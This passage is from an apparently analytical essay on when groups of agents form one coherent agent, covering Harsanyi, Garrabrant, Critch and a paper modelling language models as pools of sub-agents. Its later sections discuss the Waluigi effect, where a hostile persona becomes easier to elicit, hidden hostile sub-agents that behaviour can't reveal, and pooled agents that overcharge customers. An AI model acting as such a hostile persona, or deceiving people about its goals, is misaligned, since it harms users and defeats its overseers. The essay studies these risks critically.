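One commenter on Ngo's proposal defends the lopsided result even with straight-line utilities, because both parties may expect to gain from it beforehand. Suppose they share 12 dollars a day for cakes, and each day a coin toss decides whose cakes cost 1 dollar and whose cost 2. If each spends half the money, each gets 6 cakes on good days and 3 on bad days, an average of 4.5. If they merge and spend everything on whoever's cakes are cheaper that day, each gets 12 cakes half the time and none otherwise, an average of 6. Someone who values cake in proportion to its amount should accept that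 deal.

Ngo agrees, but replies that the deal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Both parties have reason to lie about what it costs to supply them. A party that learns it will get no more cake has reason to leave. A friend of Alice's could offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, and Bob's money would then go to feeding Alice.

Another commenter argues that two AIs would still merge into a maximiser of a weighted sum. They would want a merger that couldn't be improved for one without making it worse for the other, and the mergers that meet this condition are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum, with a coin toss to settle ties. Ngo answers that the two AIs may have no safe way to merge like this. In a marriage, the most consistent arrangement might be for one spouse to decide everything while taking full account of the other's wishes. Few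 people would agree to this, because nothing would make the deciding spouse keep doing so. Most couples would rather each keep some power, even if their decisions sometimes clash.

Two AIs, unlike spouses, might be able to hand over their resources to a new AI while both watch it being built. Ngo thinks this works only if each AI's goal is written explicitly in its code, which is not the case for a neural network. Even with explicit goals, an agent that wants a better deal could, for example, falsely claim that it gets furious without cake, and then change itself to make the claim true.

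Ngo's objections concern how a group could come to satisfy the second assumption and keep satisfying it, so they don't refute Harsanyi. They seem particularly serious for teams like the lunchroom shop, since nobody can read a utility function off a language model. Ngo proposes that the members agree on a procedure, such as a market, an auction, a vote, or having one person cut the cake and the other choose.

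### Multiplying instead of adding

Garrabrant instead proposes maximising the average logarithm of the members' expected utilities. For the cake, the group then maximises $\log x + \log(1-x)$, where $x$ is Alice's share. Giving Alice a little more raises the first term at the rate $1/x$ and lowers the second at the rate $1/(1-x)$. These rates are equal only at $x = 1/2$, so the group splits the cake equally.

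Maximising this sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product $x(1-x)$. The product is 0.25 for an equal split, 0.09 for a 90–10 split and 0 if one person gets everything. The mathematician John Nash proposed this solution for bargaining in 1950. Garrabrant calls the wider approach geometric rationality, because averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean. Logarithmic pooling similarly combines the members' probabilities using a geometric mean.

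The method also solves the Cookie Monster problem. Multiplying Alice's utilities by ten only adds $\log 10$ to the total, whatever the group does, so it changes no decision. The group still has to decide how much weight each member gets and which outcome has zero utility for each of them. In bargaining, that outcome is usually what each person would get without a deal. If Alice could get 40% of the cake by fighting and Bob 20%, the group would maximise $(x-0.4)(0.8-x)$, where $x$ is Alice's share, and Alice would get 60%. So the method splits the cake equally only when the members have equal bargaining power, and a member that can threaten the others gets more.

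Garrabrant's main result is that multiplying utilities reconciles two views of fairness. A utilitarian maximises the sum of utilities, and an egalitarian maximises the utility of whoever is worst off. Given the zero points and how much each person counts, the utilities can always be scaled so that both can recommend the action that Nash's solution picks. For example, if half a cake counts as 1 for both Alice and Bob, the sum is 2 for every split. The utilitarian then considers all splits equally good, including the equal split that the egalitarian prefers.

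This requires giving up the *independence* axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if a group prefers one option to another, it should still prefer it after mixing the same chance of some third option into both. Garrabrant's example of a reasonable violation is a married couple choosing a city. Alice prefers Atlanta, Bob prefers Boston, and Bob might get a job in California that he would love. The utilities in the table are made up, with California worth 10 to Bob and 1 to Alice.

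| Plan | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1.0 | 8.8 |

When the California job isn't an option, the couple prefer Boston. When they have an 80% chance of the job, they prefer Atlanta as their fallback, because Bob already expects to do well and it seems fair for Alice to get her way in the remaining cases. A couple who added their utilities could never switch like this, because the California job would add the same amount to both plans and cancel out.

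Independence is controversial even for individuals. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the standard objection is that it conflicts with some preferences that seem rational, such as paying extra for certainty. The usual defence is that people who violate it are easy to exploit. For example, if the job falls through and the couple now prefer Boston to Atlanta, they will pay a penny to anyone who offers to switch them, and so pay to undo their own plan.

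Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, since they chose a policy in advance and will stick to it. That reply depends heavily on Bob keeping his word. He has just lost the job he wanted, he would rather live in Boston, and he is being sent to Atlanta, for the sake of fairness, to make up for good luck he didn't have. He is in the same position as someone who has lost a coin toss for the cake.

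Commenters suggest two ways for the couple to be fair without giving up independence. The couple could adopt a utility function that makes Atlanta worth more if Bob did not get the offer, and they would then be ordinary maximisers of expected utility. Or Bob could pay Alice to move to Boston. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* has a similar example, in which two people bargaining over tokens agree to share them, though both would be better off if Bob took them all and Alice got a fair share of his money. Garrabrant replies that adequate compensation may not be possible for a decision as big as where to live. AI agents in a business could often pay each other, so the case for multiplying is weaker there.

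### Groups without a goal

A group that chooses by multiplying its members' expected utilities may prefer a coin toss to any certain outcome. If two people want a cake that can't be cut, giving it to either one makes the product 0, while a coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and makes the product 0.25. *unpacking geometric rationality* attributes this preference for lotteries to the multiplication itself. An expected utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes, and Vanessa Kosoy uses this fact to test whether a group has a goal at all, in her toy model of the two coin-flippers in the comments under Kulveit's text.

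In Kosoy's definition, an observer can ascribe a belief $\zeta$ and a utility function $u$ to an agent that makes the decision $d^*$ if $d^*$ is the only decision that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \zeta(d),\; o \sim G(d,w)}\,[u(o)].$$

Here $\zeta(d)$ is what the agent believes about the rest of the world if it decides on $d$, and $G$ is the process that turns the decision and the state of the world into an outcome $o$. The word "only" rules out the constant utility function, which any object maximises whatever it does.

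Kosoy's two players play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the player who wants the coins to differ believes that the opponent will copy any fixed choice, heads and tails each have an expected utility of 0 and flipping the coin has 0.5, so this player has an ascribable goal. The same reasoning works for the player who wants a match and expects the opponent to do the opposite of any fixed choice.

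The pair as a whole has no reason to flip coins, because it has no opponent who could anticipate its choices. The four possible results can be pictured as the corners of a pyramid, with the double flip at the middle. A utility function slopes in one direction across the pyramid, so its highest point can be a corner but never the middle alone. If both players pick heads, the pair is at a corner, and we can ascribe to it the goal of getting two heads.

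Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic, and its result depends on where one draws the line around the group. If the pair were playing against a third person who tried to guess their coins, flipping twice could be their single best decision. The definition is also awkward for groups that care about fairness, because two people who toss a coin to decide who gets an indivisible cake would have no ascribable goal, although anyone watching could tell what they were trying to do.

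A group may also lack the coherent beliefs that Harsanyi's second assumption requires. List and Pettit studied the *discursive dilemma*, in which members with consistent opinions form a group whose opinions are inconsistent. Suppose three agents run a shop and vote on whether customers want tungsten cubes ($p$) and whether the supplier is reliable ($q$). The shop should order cubes only if both are true.

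| | $p$ | $q$ | $p$ and $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts $p$ (customers want the cubes), a majority accepts $q$ (the supplier is reliable), and a majority rejects "$p$ and $q$". The shop's beliefs are therefore inconsistent, even though each agent's are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every combination of consistent opinions, treats all members equally and decides every proposition in the same way.

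The shop could avoid this inconsistency by voting only on $p$ and $q$ and deducing the conclusion from the results. It would then order the cubes, even though two of its three agents think it shouldn't. If it voted only on the conclusion, it wouldn't order them. So predicting the shop's decision requires knowing the voting procedure as well as what each agent believes. The procedure may also change what the agents say. If the shop votes on $p$ and $q$ separately, the second agent can block the order by pretending to doubt that customers want cubes.

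Part of the trouble comes from making the agents answer yes or no. If they reported probabilities instead, the shop could average them, and an average of coherent probability distributions is always coherent. But if the shop averages its members' beliefs and adds up their goals, the members may find that they could have made a better deal.

### When members expect different things

Harsanyi's lotteries have probabilities that everyone agrees on. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch (2017) considers two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. He looks for *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning those that cannot be made better for one player without becoming worse for the other. He proves that a machine following such a policy must use each player's own beliefs to judge what is good for that player. It must also give more weight over time to the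 player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

The rule for the weights is simple. After an observation $o$, the machine multiplies each player's weight by the probability which that player had given to $o$. If the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1, the new weight of player $i$ is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,P_i(o)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)}.$$

Suppose two players start with equal weights, and the first gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. If it rains, the weights are in the ratio 0.45 to 0.15, so they become 0.75 and 0.25. A second rainy day with the same forecasts would raise the first player's weight to 0.9. If the first day is dry instead, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.35, and the first player's weight drops to 0.125. A player who gives probability 0 to something that then happens permanently loses all influence.

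This changes whose wishes count, although it looks like Bayes' rule. Critch explains it as a bet. In his example, Alice and Bob's robot is going to divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this.

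No machine with fixed weights can carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below one third, Bob always does. In between, the machine always splits it. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options score equally, but Critch shows that breaking the tie by colour doesn't help. If the weights can shift, a red cake raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, which is enough for her to get it all. If each had been only 60% sure, her weight would rise to just 0.6 and the machine would still split the cake. Alice and Bob would also prefer the split in that case, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

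*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the machine to someone arbitrating a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects nothing else the bettors do, but the arbitrator needs it to decide which of them to pay.

If the players have the same beliefs, their weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's sum. If their beliefs differ, the machine can still be described as a single maximiser of expected utility, but it acts as if a hidden coin flip had decided whether Alice or Bob is right about both how the world works and what is worth wanting. Critch calls this coin a fiction. The players' goals add up to one goal only when each player's beliefs are attached to their goals. The machine has no separate beliefs of its own, so a designer can't correct its view of the facts without also changing whose goals it serves.

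The cake bet is suspicious because Alice and Bob together expect 54 from a cake that can provide at most 40. An outsider who thinks red and green equally likely would expect each of them to get 15 from the bet, less than each would get from splitting the cake. They both agree to the deal only because at least one of them is badly wrong. Critch assumes that they already know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own, and he calls this assumption critical. If Alice knew that Bob had seen something she hadn't, she would want to learn from him rather than bet against him.

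This matters if one player is a person and the other is an AI system that predicts better. A person who trusted their own forecasts could agree to such a deal expecting to benefit, then lose most of their influence over the machine as the observations came in. Someone who knew that the AI predicted better should adopt its forecasts before making the deal, and would then have no difference in forecasts to bet on.

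Critch lists other gaps. The players may lie about their beliefs and goals, or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal. Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement, because a machine that serves only Alice can meet it. The theorem specifies how the weights should change after each observation, but the players still have to bargain over the initial weights.

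## When does every part gain from joining the whole?

A group can have a single goal even if some of its members would have been better off not joining. When Ngo's merged agent gives Alice the whole cake, Bob gains nothing by joining. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and the same Ngo (2026) ask when a merger makes every member better off by that member's own standards.

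In their theory an agent is simply a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution describes both what the agent expects and what it steers towards. Agent $i$'s utility for an outcome $o$ is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome:

$$U_i(o) = \ln P_i(o).$$

Suppose Alice, left to herself, has pizza on 79% of evenings, sushi on 20% and curry on 1%. Her utility is −0.24 for pizza, −1.61 for sushi and −4.61 for curry. These utilities are all negative, but only the differences between them matter.

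Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm with language models in mind. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Developers train it by raising the log-probability it gives to the text in its training data, so Lee and colleagues treat log-probability as the model's implicit goal. They aim to describe such a model as a composite of sub-agents, each with its own probability distribution.

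### Two ways to pool

Suppose Bob is Alice's mirror image. He has curry on 20% of evenings and sushi on 1%. If they move in together and always eat the same thing, they need one distribution for the household. The *linear pool* averages their probabilities, with weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1. The *logarithmic pool* multiplies them, each raised to its weight, and divides by a constant $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

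$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o), \qquad P_{\text{log}}(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

| | Sushi | Curry | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.790 |
| Bob | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.790 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.790 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.898 |

The linear pool amounts to tossing a coin every evening to choose who decides, which is the random-dictator rule from the simulated countries. Strong dislike counts for more under the logarithmic pool. Bob hardly ever eats sushi and Alice hardly ever eats curry, so the household rarely eats either, and most of the probability this frees goes to pizza. A member who gives an outcome probability zero vetoes it, although Lee and colleagues mostly assume that no member does this.

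Taking logarithms shows why the multiplying rule suits their theory:

$$\ln P_{\text{log}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i \ln P_i(o) - \ln Z.$$

The household's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions plus a constant, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Like Alice and Bob, the household is a distribution whose logarithm is its utility, so the theory meets Kulveit's same-type requirement.

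### The welfare gap

A member gains from joining if it gets more utility on average when the group's distribution decides what happens than when its own does. The difference is its *welfare gap*:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ln P_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\ln P_i].$$

Two standard quantities from information theory make it easier to see when the gap is positive. The *entropy* of a distribution, $H(P) = -\sum_o P(o)\ln P(o)$, measures how uncertain it is. It is 0 if one outcome is certain, 0.69 for a fair coin, and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_o P(o)\ln\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}$, measures how poorly $Q$ approximates $P$. It is 0 if the two are the same and positive otherwise, and it becomes very large when an outcome is likely under $P$ but nearly impossible under $Q$.

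The second average in the gap is just $-H(P_i)$. In the first, one can write $\ln P_i$ as $\ln P - \ln\frac{P}{P_i}$, which gives $-H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|P_i)$. So

$$\Delta_i = H(P_i) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|P_i).$$

Since the divergence is never negative, a member can gain only if the pool has less entropy than the member does. For everyone to gain, the pool must be more certain than each member was alone, by enough to outweigh its divergence from that member. The three examples below each pair a version of Alice with a mirror-image Bob, using equal weights and a logarithmic pool, so Bob's gap always equals hers.

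| Alice (sushi, curry, pizza) | Her entropy | Pool's entropy | Divergence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.01, 0.79 | 0.5542 | 0.3993 | 0.1285 | +0.0264 |
| 0.20, 0.02, 0.78 | 0.5939 | 0.5008 | 0.0982 | −0.0051 |
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.8979 | 0.9105 | 0.0551 | −0.0677 |

The original Alice and Bob both gain about 0.026. In the last row both lose about 0.068, because they don't mind each other's dishes enough to suppress them, and the household ends up slightly less certain than either of them was. A more certain household isn't enough for both to gain. In the middle row, the household's entropy is well below Alice's, but the divergence cancels the whole difference.

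Lee and colleagues prove that such gains are possible for any number of members if there are at least three outcomes. Their construction follows the pattern in the top row. Each of $n$ members puts most of its probability on a shared favourite, a small probability $\varepsilon$ on a private outcome, and a far smaller one, $\varepsilon^{n+1}$, on everyone else's private outcomes. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, every member gains under any weights that don't give one member all the weight.

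### When somebody has to lose

Under the linear pool, it is impossible for anyone to gain unless somebody else loses. Averaging makes distributions less certain, and the pool's entropy exceeds the members' average entropy by exactly $\sum_i \beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P_i\|P)$. Adding up the gaps with their weights therefore gives

$$\sum_i \beta_i\Delta_i = -\sum_i \beta_i\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_i\|P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\|P_i)\big].$$

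The right-hand side can't be positive, and it is zero only if all members are identical. If a coin toss decides dinner, even Alice and Bob in the top row lose about 0.285 each, mainly because on more than 10% of evenings each must now eat the dish they can't stand.

The logarithmic pool has the same problem when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the choice is between pizza and sushi, and Alice has pizza with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.6. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. The pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, about 2.45 to 1, so the household has pizza with probability 0.71. If $x_i$ is a member's probability and $x$ the pool's, the gap simplifies to

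$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i)\ln\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

Bob gains 0.045 because the household eats more of the dish he prefers, and Alice loses 0.125 because it eats less. Changing the weights doesn't help, since the pool always lies between their two probabilities and whoever likes pizza more gets less of it than before. If they prefer different dishes, both lose. For example, if their probabilities for pizza are 0.8 and 0.3, the pool is 0.57 and they lose 0.32 and 0.23.

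Some sets of members can't all gain from joining, however many outcomes there are. For example, suppose three friends each eat a different favourite dish 90% of the time and the other two dishes 5% of the time each. If each friend cares only about how often the group has their favourite, each gains only if the group has it more than 90% of the time. The group can't have two dishes that often, so at least two friends lose under any weights. Lee and colleagues prove that such sets exist for any number of members.

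Making the members nearly alike doesn't help either. If every member differs only slightly from the pool, their weighted gaps cancel to a first approximation, so one member's gain is another's loss. The proof excludes the special case where every gap is zero to that approximation. Lee and colleagues conclude that copying an agent and slightly changing the copies can't give a designer a group in which every member gains.

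### What sort of gain this is

These results are proven, so the doubts are about what they describe. By her own utilities, Alice would do best to have pizza every evening. That would give her −0.24 on average instead of −0.55, an improvement of 0.32, which is about twelve times her gain from living with Bob. She doesn't need Bob for this. Any agent in the theory that isn't indifferent between all outcomes can gain by itself by becoming more decisive. Lee and colleagues show, as a step in one of their proofs, that raising such an agent's probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescaling them always benefits it.

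An economist would normally compare what a member gets in the group with the best it could do alone. The welfare gap instead compares the member's result in the group with what it would get by choosing at random in its usual proportions. A positive gap could therefore mean only that the group is less erratic than its members. Similarly, majority voting made groups more decisive in the slot-machine experiments of Waade and colleagues.

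The appeal to training is also weaker than it looks. Training scores a language model on how much probability it gives to text that people wrote. The welfare gap instead scores a member on the outcomes the pool produces. An agent that tried to maximise that score would always pick the outcome it considers most probable, whereas a model trained on text learns to reproduce the text's variety.

The two-outcome impossibility disappears if what agents want can differ from what they tend to do. The paper begins with a more general definition that allows this, in which a member can have any utility function and gains whenever the pool shifts probability towards outcomes it values. Suppose Alice nearly always eats pizza but wants sushi, and Bob nearly always eats sushi but wants pizza. With equal weights, the household has each dish half the time, and both are much better off. Such preferences are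 strange, but a person with a bad habit is a bit like Alice or Bob.

The results also depend on how finely the outcomes are described. If the only outcomes are pizza and no pizza, Alice and Bob both give pizza a probability of 0.79, the pool does too, and neither gains. If sushi and curry are listed separately, the pool gives pizza a probability of 0.9 and both gain. The linear pool doesn't have this defect, because it gives pizza the same probability under both descriptions. The vocabulary fixes the list of outcomes for a language model's next token, but nothing obvious fixes it for a firm or a team of AI agents.

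### Parts of parts

A theory of nested agents should also work when a member is itself made of agents. Logarithmic pooling does so in one respect. If we replace Alice with sub-agents that pool to exactly her distribution, and divide her weight among them in proportion to their weights in that pool, the household's distribution doesn't change. We can then split the sub-agents in the same way.

A distribution can be split into members in far too many ways. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros is the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct members, with almost any weights. With two equally weighted members, we can choose almost any $P_2$ and solve for the other, which is proportional to $P^2/P_2$. For example, a model that does something harmful in 1% of cases is the pool of one member that would do harm in 2% of cases and another that would in about 0.5%. It is also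 the pool of a member that would do harm in 90% of cases and another that would in about one case in 88,000.

Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so a model's behaviour in one situation can't show whether it contains a hostile sub-agent. Determining which description is right would require evidence beyond the pooled distribution, such as evidence about the inside of the model. By a further theorem, one can fix some of the members in advance, with any goals at all, and still find others that compensate for them.

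Gains don't pass down from a member to its sub-agents either. Let Alice consist of two equally weighted parts.

| | Sushi | Curry | Pizza | Gap in the household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.790 | +0.03 |
| Her sushi-loving part | 0.692 | 0.035 | 0.273 | −0.63 |
| Her pizza-loving part | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.974 | −0.43 |

The two parts pool to Alice's distribution, and she gains from living with Bob. But both parts lose, because a 90% chance of pizza is far too high for one and slightly too low for the other. Lee and colleagues prove that any group in which everyone gains has a member who can be split so that at least one part loses. It is enough for one part to consider an outcome almost impossible when the group sometimes produces it.

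This matters for the hope of a scale-free theory because the same pooling rule applies at every level, but a benefit at one level may not extend to the others. Whether every part gains depends on what counts as a part, and the previous theorem implies that there are endless ways to choose the parts. For example, a person might gladly join a firm even though one of their own sub-agents, the desire for sleep, is worse off. Someone who wants all the sub-agents to benefit therefore has to check each level separately.

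One theorem shows that if a group's distribution can be divided among members who all gain, so can every distribution close enough to it, though the members have to shift a little as well. The theorem doesn't specify how close. The original Alice and Bob have little margin for such shifts, since both go from gaining to losing if each has the other's dish on 2% of evenings instead of 1%, with pizza making up the difference.

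### Luigi and Waluigi

The paper applies its framework to a problem in AI safety, the *Waluigi effect*, named after Luigi's spiteful counterpart in Nintendo's games. After developers train a language model to be helpful, for example, it can become easier to elicit the opposite behaviour, often through role-play. To explain this, Lee and colleagues treat the model as a logarithmic pool of personas, one of which, Luigi, is benevolent, and ask what happens to the other personas when Luigi gains weight.

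Each member has a profile, $v_i(o) = \ln P_i(o) - \mathbb{E}_P[\ln P_i]$, which measures how much the member likes outcome $o$ compared with its average under the whole's distribution $P$. Two members are opposed if their profiles are negatively correlated, that is, if $\langle v_i, v_j\rangle_P = \sum_o P(o)v_i(o)v_j(o) < 0$. When the weights change by small amounts $\Delta\beta_i$, the whole's log-probabilities change by approximately $\sum_i \Delta\beta_i v_i$.

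Now raise Luigi's weight by $\delta$, and require that the whole's log-probabilities move by no more than $\varepsilon$, a typical size that weights each outcome by its probability. Leaving out a small approximation error, and writing $v_L$ for Luigi's profile, the theorem is

$$\sum_{\text{opposed } i}(\Delta\beta_i)^{+}\,|\langle v_i,v_L\rangle_P| \;\ge\; \delta\|v_L\|_P^2 \;-\; \varepsilon\|v_L\|_P \;-\! \sum_{\text{other } j}(\Delta\beta_j)^{-}\langle v_j,v_L\rangle_P.$$

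The left side adds up the increases in the weights of members opposed to Luigi. The right side is Luigi's extra push, minus how far the whole may move, minus whatever Luigi's allies give up by losing weight. If Luigi pushes harder and the whole stays where it is, either his allies are pushing less or his opponents are pushing harder too.

Suppose, for example, that a model can help, ignore or harm a user. Luigi's probabilities for these actions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Waluigi's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and a neutral member gives each a third.

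| Weights of Luigi, Waluigi, neutral | Help | Ignore | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 32.4% | 35.2% | 32.4% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 32.0% | 36.1% | 32.0% |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 38.4% | 34.8% | 26.8% |

In the second row, Luigi gains weight and the model behaves almost as before, which is possible only because Waluigi gains weight too. In the third row, Luigi's extra weight comes from Waluigi, and the model does less harm. Anyone training the model would want this third outcome. The theorem excludes it only by assuming that the model's overall behavior barely changes.

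Lee and colleagues give two reasons for that assumption. One is that a larger change might take the model out of the region in which all its personas gain, but they don't show that anything in training protects those gains. The other is that developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original version during fine-tuning, so that it keeps its skills. Developers do this, but the theorem requires the permitted change to be smaller than the change that Luigi's extra weight would cause by itself, and developers who fine-tune a model to be more helpful presumably allow enough change for it to become so.

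The paper also highlights a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposed member and no other member loses weight, and concludes that Waluigi's weight must then rise. But the weights always add up to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and nobody else loses any, Waluigi has to lose some. No change of weights fits all the conditions, so this version of the result never applies. The general inequality still holds, and it implies that Waluigi's weight must rise when the extra weight comes from members with no stake either way, like the neutral one in the example.

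Even then, the theorem covers only weights and doesn't model what a user can provoke, which is what the Waluigi effect is about. If both personas have become stronger, a clever prompt might more easily push the model towards the bad one. Modelling this would be a natural next step.

### Bringing out Waluigi in order to suppress him

Lee and colleagues recommend a strategy they call *Waluigi shattering*, in which developers first bring out the hostile persona and then suppress it. They claim that, to a first approximation, this reduces the probability of harm strictly more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same total change to the model.

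The proof goes as follows. Let $A$ be the set of harmful outcomes and $g_A$ the function that is $1 - P(A)$ on harmful outcomes and $-P(A)$ on all others. The quickest way to reduce harm is to move the model's log-probabilities in the direction $-g_A$. But reweighting the existing personas can only produce combinations of their profiles, which form a space $S_0$. The best possible reduction is then $\varepsilon\,\ell_0$, where $\ell_0$ is the length of the part of $g_A$ that lies in $S_0$. Bringing out Waluigi adds his profile $w$ to the available directions. If $u$ is the part of $w$ that the old profiles couldn't already produce, the length grows from $\ell_0$ to $\ell_1$, where

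$$\ell_1^2 - \ell_0^2 = \frac{\big(\sum_o P(o)\,u(o)\,g_A(o)\big)^2}{\sum_o P(o)\,u(o)^2}.$$

The whole advantage comes from comparing a developer who has an extra kind of update with one who doesn't. Similarly, a boat that can move only north and south will get closer to a harbour in the north-east if it can also move east and west. A benevolent new persona would work as well as a hostile one if its profile had the same new part, since the developer can push the benevolent persona up instead of down.

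The advantage is zero if the existing personas can already produce $w$, or if the new part of $w$ has no correlation with harm. The main text states the theorem without these conditions, which appear in the appendix. In the three-outcome example above, Luigi and Waluigi can together already produce every possible direction, so bringing out another persona would give no advantage.

Real training also changes a network's parameters directly and isn't limited to reweighting a fixed set of personas, so a developer who only strengthens Luigi is probably less constrained than the theorem assumes. The budget covers only the final change to the model, not the intermediate stage when the developer has deliberately made it more hostile. There may be good reasons to train on bad behaviour to remove it, but this theorem gives no evidence that doing so works better in practice.

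### Looking for the parts in real models

The paper contains no experiments, and Lee and colleagues describe the Waluigi analysis as a theoretical baseline. They use "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as names for components of a probability model and don't claim to have found either inside a trained network. If such components exist, the theorems constrain how they combine.

The last step of a language model turns a score for every possible next token into a probability by exponentiating and rescaling. If each score is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, exponentiating turns the sum into a product, and the result is a logarithmic pool. We can therefore calculate welfare gaps for parts of a real network without deciding whether those parts are agents.

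In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor did this for three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They divided each network's components into groups and called a division feasible if no group had a negative gap. Among random divisions, feasible ones were easy to find in Llama, rare in Pythia and absent in Gemma. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate divisions over many rounds, found a feasible division in all but one of the conditions they tried on trained models.

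A thorough search may find something in almost any large system, so the comparison with scrambled networks is more informative. When Ren and colleagues shuffled the models' parameters while preserving their overall spread, feasible divisions became much harder to find in every condition, both by search and at random. The gap therefore seems to reflect something that training produces. The researchers leave open whether this is a structure of sub-agents or only a broader way in which the parts of a trained network fit together. Two of the three researchers also wrote the original paper, so this is not an independent check.

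A network whose parts all gain from joining could still be unsafe, because the welfare gap doesn't include effects on anyone outside the group. Suppose Alice and Bob are sales agents, and their options are overcharging the customer instead of pizza, and two kinds of honest discount instead of sushi and curry. Pooling raises the probability of overcharging from 79% to 90%, and both agents still gain 0.026.

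## Can rules be set so that self-interested parts serve the whole?

Harsanyi's weighted sum and the pools of Lee and colleagues both take the members' goals as known. But usually the only way to find out what an agent wants is to ask it, and it may lie. Suppose a shop has one free shelf. The sales agent values putting cold drinks there 3 points more than tungsten cubes, and the finance agent values cubes 5 points more than drinks. If both report honestly and the shop adds up the reports, cubes win by 2 points. So the sales agent does better to report 6, the finance agent then does better to report 10, and soon the reports carry no information about what either wants.

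Ngo responds to this problem by looking for rules that the agents would agree on among themselves. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who began their work at NASA in the 1990s, instead have an outside designer choose each agent's reward.

### Bargaining over procedures

In Ngo's proposal, coalitional agency, an agent is a coalition of sub-agents that compete and cooperate under agreed procedures, and each sub-agent is itself a coalition. He wants the procedures to be *incentive-compatible*, meaning each participant does best by reporting and acting truthfully.

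His simplest example is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. The chooser does best to take the piece they like more, and the cutter can guarantee themselves half by cutting two pieces they like equally. Strictly speaking, this procedure isn't incentive-compatible either. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, and the cutter likes both equally but knows the chooser likes only chocolate. The cutter can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser takes the first piece, and the cutter gets about three quarters of the cake.

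Ngo's other examples include giving each sub-agent its own type of decision, picking a sub-agent at random to make each decision, and having one sub-agent choose another to delegate to. He thinks agents should bargain over procedures like these instead of outcomes. To settle outcomes in advance, the shop's agents would have to agree on what to do in every situation they might face, including a broken fridge and an engineer who wants to buy onions in January, and nobody could list them all. A rule that the finance agent sets prices and the sales agent picks products also covers situations that nobody foresaw.

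Ngo suggests that ordinary bargaining theory could still select the procedure. For example, if letting the finance agent decide everything is worth 8 to it and 2 to the sales agent, and dividing the decisions is worth 6 and 5 to them, Nash's method multiplies each pair of values and picks the division, because 6 × 5 = 30 is more than 8 × 2 = 16.

A rule about who sets prices has no beliefs or goals, so Kulveit's objection that a contract isn't an agent applies to it too. Ngo therefore wants a more elaborate procedure from which an observer could infer beliefs and goals.

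### A market for beliefs

To find one, he starts again from active inference. He takes an agent with many layers of beliefs and goals, and defines a sub-agent as a roughly consistent cluster of them. A sub-agent might be someone's beliefs and desires about a single object if the standard of consistency is strict, or a whole ideology if it is looser.

When the clusters make different predictions, the usual model averages them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. But a sub-agent could then gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. Ngo would replace the average with a prediction market, in which sub-agents buy and sell tickets that pay out if a particular event happens.

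Suppose cold drinks will sell only if Friday is hot, and a ticket pays 1 dollar if it is. A forecasting agent thinks the chance of a hot Friday is 90%, the sales agent thinks it is 50%, and each has 50 dollars. At a price of 60 cents, the forecaster expects to gain 30 cents a ticket, so it buys. The sales agent values a ticket at only 50 cents, so it sells. The price moves until purchases match sales.

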